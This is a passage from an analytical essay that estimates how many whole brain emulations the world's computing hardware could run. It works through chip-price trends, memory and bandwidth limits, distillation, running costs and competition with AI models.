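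Large budgets also mean that late neuroscience need not lead to a high overshoot. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an Amazon data centre used by Anthropic at $35 billion. The centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs $50,000, including the building and its equipment. A copy that needs 20,000 of them would cost $1 billion, which makes today's overshoot 0.001, the lowest value possible in a hardware-limited run. A copy that needs a million would cost $50 billion, for an overshoot of 0.00002. The largest AI companies could conceivably pay for either. Computing could therefore be ready decades before a million dollars would buy one copy.

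How long that takes depends on hardware prices. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent per year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. This is slightly faster than the slow trend from 2008. Growth since 2016 has been similar, with Nvidia's GB300 chip giving about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did that year. But growth has been uneven. It was only 6 per cent per year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Extrapolating from either period alone would give a very different forecast.

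The table shows the resulting overshoot, assuming that the cost of the whole data centre falls as fast as the cost of the chips. The bandwidth columns use the slower trend of 1.6-fold growth every two years at constant prices. The year 2048 is based on Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s.

| H100-equivalents per copy | Overshoot today | In 2048, speed trend | In 2048, bandwidth trend | Reaches 1, speed trend | Reaches 1, bandwidth trend |
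|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.2 | 2044 | 2056 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 2054 | 2073 |

Even if biology delays emulation for another 22 years, a million dollars might buy six copies or a small fraction of one, rather than the thousands or billions in the model's high runs. It would buy many more copies only if the brain were far simpler to run than these estimates assume, or if someone invented much better hardware.

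The model also has scanning start in any year from 2014 to 2044, a range that is now partly out of date. Sandberg had in mind an industrial effort to scan whole brains, whereas the US government's current mapping project aims to map only a thirtieth of a mouse brain. If the effort he meant has not started, 40 per cent of the possible start dates have already passed, and the average start date moves from 2029 to 2035. Later scanning and neuroscience, like larger budgets, make it more likely that computing will be ready first.

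### The world's total in the late 2040s

The overshoot is really a measure of price. The total number of copies also depends on how many chips the world has bought. The 40 million H100-equivalents now in operation could run about 2,000 copies at 20,000 each, 40 at a million each, or fewer than three at the 15 million needed for the corrected electrophysiology level. Three growth rates cover a reasonable range of what might happen next:

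- **Slow, 1.3-fold per year.** AI 2027 split its forecast of 2.25-fold annual growth into a 1.35-fold improvement in chips and a 1.65-fold increase in production. If production stopped growing, the improvement in chips would be most of what remained.
- **Middle, 1.5-fold per year.** The world keeps spending the same amount on AI chips, and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent per year.
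- **Fast, 2.3-fold per year.** This is the rate at which the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

Continued for 22 years, they give these totals for 2048 if every AI chip in the world ran emulations:

| Growth | H100-equivalents in 2048 | Copies at 20,000 each | Copies at 1 million each | Copies at 15 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13 billion | 640,000 | 13,000 | 860 |
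| Middle | 300 billion | 15 million | 300,000 | 20,000 |
| Fast | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 180 billion | 3.6 billion | 240 million |

The fast row is not a realistic forecast. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. With performance per dollar growing by 49 per cent a year, even sustaining 2.3-fold annual growth would require spending to rise by over 50 per cent a year. Spending would reach $100 trillion by about 2037, close to the current output of the world economy.

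Electricity would run short at about the same time. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. Even if that trend continued, by around 2035 chips on the fast path would need as much power as the whole world generates now. The trend can't continue through the 2040s with conventional chips, because they would reach their limit of a 200-fold improvement in about 15 years.

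The *Compute Forecast* of the Europe 2031 scenario projects an earlier slowdown. It projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts in 2031, with annual growth in power falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Computing power would grow faster than electrical power because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt, but the fast path would still end by the early 2030s.

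If fast growth lasts five more years and slow growth follows, the total for 2048 would be about 220 billion H100-equivalents, not far below the middle row. The middle row may be too low for the early years. One year's sales now make up most of the world's stock, so the stock would keep growing quickly for a while even if spending stayed flat.

But if spending is constant and memory bandwidth limits an emulation, 2,000 copies grow to about 350,000 by 2048, below even the slow row. The slow and middle rows therefore seem to give a fair range, from hundreds of thousands of copies to about 15 million at the target requirement of 20,000 H100-equivalents per copy. At the requirement estimated from existing simulations, the range is 13,000 to 300,000. Giving emulations only one per cent of the chips would divide all of these numbers by 100.

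An earlier arrival would mean far fewer copies. If AI solved the biology by 2036, the whole stock of chips could run 28,000 to 115,000 copies at the target cost, or about 550 to 2,300 if each copy needed a million chips.

Because the growth compounds, a difference in the annual rate that looks small moves the date of the millionth copy by decades. At the target cost, going from 2,000 copies to a million takes a 500-fold increase:

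| H100-equivalents per copy | Increase needed for a million copies | Years at 2.3-fold growth | Years at 1.5-fold growth | Years at 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 times | 7 | 15 | 24 |
| 1 million | 25,000 times | 12 | 25 | 39 |
| 15 million | 375,000 times | 15 | 32 | 49 |

Seven years is barely possible, since the chips would use nearly half as much electricity as the world now generates. The other two times in the fast column are too long, because money and electricity would run out first. The emulations in the bottom row would also require much larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about a quarter of what one electrophysiology-level copy would need.

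## How the number would change after the first emulation

The counts so far apply to when the first emulation works. After that, its makers can experiment on it as it runs, and what they learn could greatly reduce the computing power each later copy needs.

### Removing unnecessary detail

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to include more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know from experience which processes a model could omit. Two participants in their workshop guessed level 8 or 9 at first and level 4 or 5 once the technology matured. The roadmap estimates that level 8, which tracks the states of protein complexes, requires 10²⁷ FLOP/s and 100 million terabytes of memory. All of today's AI chips together have about 3 million terabytes, so an emulation at that level would need far larger computers. A machine just large enough to run one would have enough speed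 for a billion level 4 emulations but enough memory for only 12,500, so switching to level 4 would raise the number from one to 12,500 without any new hardware.

Researchers might find out what they could omit by starting two copies from the same saved state, removing one process from one of them and comparing the results. Even identical copies would diverge after a tiny disturbance, so they would have to compare general patterns of behaviour over many runs.

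Mistakes in modelling how synapses learn could take months to show. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one human emulation at about $40,000 per hour. At five times real time, a test covering six months of experience would take five weeks and cost about $35 million per copy. A mouse emulation needs roughly a thousandth of the hardware, so the same test would cost about $35,000. Much of this work would therefore probably be done on mouse emulations before the first human emulation. If so, the first human model would already be fairly efficient, and later savings would be smaller.

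Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives reasons to think that some of the biology missing from present models would add little arithmetic. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, so even if each took as much computation as a neuron, including them would less than double the total. One study he cites found that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it processes less information. Neurons also release some chemical signals so rarely that a program would seldom need to update them. For example, a cell that produces the hormone oxytocin releases one packet of it every few seconds. These arguments are about speed and don't address the roadmap's guess that detailed glial signals would need ten times the memory.

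In the memo's central case, each synapse takes up about 94 bits, and memory determines how many chips a copy needs. Storing synapses more compactly would reduce that number to about 2,300 H100s, which is how many the arithmetic for the model's five-compartment neurons needs to run in real time. Using fewer chips without slowing the copy would also require simpler neurons, such as Izhikevich's two-variable model.

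Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical estimates that a synapse holds between slightly less than one bit of information and five bits. If a program could store synapses that compactly, the numbers would be:

| Model | What limits the number | H100s per copy | Copies on 40 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's central case | Memory | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Same neurons, 8 bits per synapse | Speed | 2,300 | 17,000 |
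| Simple neurons, 5 bits per synapse | Memory | 1,300 | 30,000 |
| Simple neurons, 1 bit per synapse | Memory | 270 | 150,000 |

Nobody knows how to get close to the lower rows. A program has to store where each synapse leads, and a full address among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits unless regularities in the wiring allow a shorter one. The table also leaves out bandwidth, which alone would require at least 3,600 H100s per copy under the memo's assumptions.

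### Matching the brain's abilities without copying its mechanism

A program that could do what a person can do without emulating a brain might need far less computing. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for any cognitive task the human brain can perform. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that this would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

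In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares the question to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. His estimates come from several methods:

| Method | Reasoning | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Model the signals between cells in just enough detail to preserve the brain's abilities | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
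| Retina | Scale up from programs that do part of the retina's work | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | Scale up from a program that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | Work out how much ordinary arithmetic an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare traffic between neurons with traffic inside supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He puts the most weight on the first method. It assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second in total. Each spike takes 1 to 100 operations. The 10¹¹ neurons each take 100 to a million operations per second. The synapses and the neurons therefore each require between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

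The top of that range is close to what an efficient emulation would need. With event-driven synapses and no lasting learning, the memo's model takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about three times the top of the range. The roadmap's higher figure for a spiking network comes mostly from updating every synapse a thousand times per second. Carlsmith acknowledges that counting time steps instead of spikes would raise his estimate to at least 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸.

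The other methods are weaker. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with a program that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images per second. To scale it up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better the program would have to be to match a person. He calls both guesses "very made-up". The energy method doesn't give a strict limit, because a brain may not work by anything like ordinary computer arithmetic.

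Dividing the world's computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does not give a forecast of the number of emulations. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and a working emulation would not automatically provide it. It also assumes ample memory and bandwidth. Fifteen H100s would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but have only 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, or one bit for every 18 synapses. A program that small could not store a particular person's wiring, even if it could perform the same tasks as the brain.

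### Distillation

A team with a working emulation might try to create such a program by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Unlike a brain model, the network could use the H100's matrix circuits, which perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. One chip would then be fast enough by Carlsmith's central estimate, if the network fit in the chip's memory.

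Distillation would usually produce a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because the internal steps would differ from the brain's. It could therefore add millions of imitations of a person without adding any emulations.

According to the memo, the cost depends on what the trainers can use as data. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could record every spike entering or leaving each region and train a replacement for it. Each simulated second would provide a huge amount of data this way, but very little if only the emulation's words and actions were useful.

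The memo's guess is that distillation could capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly cheaply. It expresses much less confidence about capturing how a person's thoughts, memories and beliefs change over months or years. The most direct way to get data on those changes is to run emulations for that long. At five times real time, one simulated year would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million, so a hundred years would cost $7 billion. A large AI company could afford this, since it would pay once and could then copy the result freely. But the company would be putting copies of somebody through a century of experience to produce training data, which the memo identifies as a serious moral concern.

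The personal part of a distilled mind could be small. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, based on memory experiments, that people learn about 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime and retain about a billion, or 125 megabytes. If that covered everything that makes someone an individual, a shared model of a human mind plus a small personal file might be enough. It probably doesn't, because much of a person's character and skill may not show up in memory tests.

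### More copies or faster ones

Spare hardware can also make existing copies faster, as Sandberg pointed out. If processing speed is the limit, running one copy at ten times real time takes about as much hardware as running ten copies at normal speed, and produces the same total amount of thinking. Ten copies could serve ten clients at once, but the single fast copy would finish a long chain of reasoning sooner.

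If memory capacity is the limit, running copies faster mostly doesn't reduce how many the hardware can run. Each copy's chips are then partly idle, so its owner can speed it up without buying more chips. In the memo, this works up to about five times real time. At that speed, each step has 20 microseconds, of which the neurons' arithmetic takes 11, leaving nine for synapses and messages. At ten times real time, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes 11.

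At best, then, 2,000 copies could do as much thinking as 10,000 people.

Using more chips per copy would raise the maximum speed but would again reduce the number of copies that could run. With 200,000 chips instead of 20,000, each chip would need only about one microsecond to update its neurons at each step. The network would then become the main obstacle, because at a hundred times real time a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to go from one chip to another and back. Programmers could loosen this limit by having chips exchange spikes less often, since many spikes take a millisecond of brain time to reach the next neuron.

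Slowing a copy down saves little when memory is the limit, because a slower copy needs just as much memory. According to a 2015 AI Impacts account, Hanson used this reasoning to estimate the speed of the slowest emulations. Halving the speed is worthwhile as long as computing costs more than memory, so the slowest copies should run at about the speed where the two cost the same. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed. By the memo's figures, memory already costs more than computing at normal speed, so there would be no reason to run copies slowly.

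Owners could save money by making copies take turns instead. At the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a two-petabyte copy on disk costs $40,000 a month, as much as running it for one hour. Loading it from storage that delivers ten terabytes per second would take just over three minutes. For twice the price of running one copy all month, an owner could keep about 700 others in storage and give each some time on the chips. The number running at once would stay the same, but far more people could exist as emulations, each awake occasionally.

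### When copying would pay

The memo compares the $40,000 hourly cost with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker. An emulation running at one to five times real time does one to five hours of work in that hour, so each hour of its work costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person. If an emulated brain needs eight hours of sleep a day, as a biological one does, each waking hour costs 50% more.

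A few people might be worth copying even at these prices. Someone whose work is worth $8,000 an hour earns about $16 million in a normal working year, and some executives and investors earn more. But much of their pay may depend on how few people can do what they do, and each copy would increase that number.

To cost no more than the $200-an-hour worker, an emulation running at normal speed has to fit on at most 100 H100s, rented at $2 an hour each. Sandberg's benchmark was a million dollars of hardware per copy. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the data centre, that buys 20 chips, which would rent for $40 an hour. The two benchmarks differ only by a factor of five.

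The table shows how far the cost has to fall from that of the memo's 20,000 chips, and how long that would take if the whole reduction came from better hardware. The first column of years uses the recent 49 per cent annual growth in performance per dollar, and the second uses the slower trend in memory bandwidth.

| Benchmark | Today's H100s per copy | Fall in cost | Years, speed trend | Years, bandwidth trend |
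|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per hour of work, at five times real time | 500 | 40 times | 9 | 16 |
| $200 per hour of work, at real time | 100 | 200 times | 13 | 23 |
| Sandberg's million dollars | 20 | 1,000 times | 17 | 29 |

If the first emulation needs a million H100s, the cost must fall 50 times further, which adds 10 to 17 years. Better software would shorten the wait but probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because a hundred of today's H100s can store only 0.4 bits per synapse. Copies that keep all their synapses will therefore need cheaper memory to compete with a $200 worker.

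Once copies earn more than they cost, their number could rise abruptly, because each additional set of chips would bring a profit. If each copy needed 100 H100-equivalents, the present stock of chips could run 400,000 copies. That is few compared with the world's workforce, so wages would fall only in the occupations the copies entered. People would stop making copies for a job once its pay fell to the cost of the hardware.

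Hanson's account of emulations who borrow money to copy themselves depends on a copy earning enough to cover the interest on its hardware. At today's prices, the lawyer in his example would have to borrow $1 billion for hardware. Interest at 5 per cent would be $50 million a year, and working 16 hours a day, every day, at $200 an hour would earn only $1.2 million. But Hanson guessed in 2008 that the first copy might cost only millions of dollars. A hundred H100-equivalents cost about $5 million, so at his price copying would be profitable almost immediately. His expectation of rapid growth is reasonable if hardware is already that cheap when the first emulation works.

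### Competition from AI

Even a copy that cost less than a human worker would have to compete with AI for chips. According to the memo, the 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. Larger future models might reduce that to about 200. The price comparison is even less favourable to emulation. An AI model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on it would cost $120,000. By the memo's own account, these comparisons are not all like for like, but the gap is so large that correcting them would hardly change the conclusion.

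Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. An emulation would have to shrink relative to AI models, and the memo gives reasons to doubt that it could. Evolution had to build brains from slow chemical parts, and much of what a brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy would reproduce all of this, whereas engineers can design an AI model for the work they want done. According to the memo, emulation will also probably require human-level AI first, so that AI would already be in use when the first emulation runs.

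Hanson's 1994 scenario did not include AI that competed with emulations for work, which explains much of the disagreement. If human-level AI comes first, the memo's scepticism about emulations as ordinary workers seems right. A chip owner would have no reason to run one emulation instead of a thousand AI workers unless a customer specifically wanted that person.

Some customers might pay the $350 million a year needed to run one copy continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom mention research and people who hope to survive as emulations. A fortune of $10 billion would keep one copy running for about 28 years. A neuroscience programme might pay for a few copies, particularly if they helped it find cheaper models.

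Governments might also want copies of people they trust, to oversee AI or help make it safe. According to the memo, this use is also doubtful, partly because small errors in an emulation could alter the person's judgement and partly because biological humans are much cheaper. The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for this in principle and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow a worldwide moratorium on AI development long enough to use them. Governments could assign chips to emulations during such a moratorium. One per cent of the present stock would run 20 copies and cost about $7 billion a year to rent.
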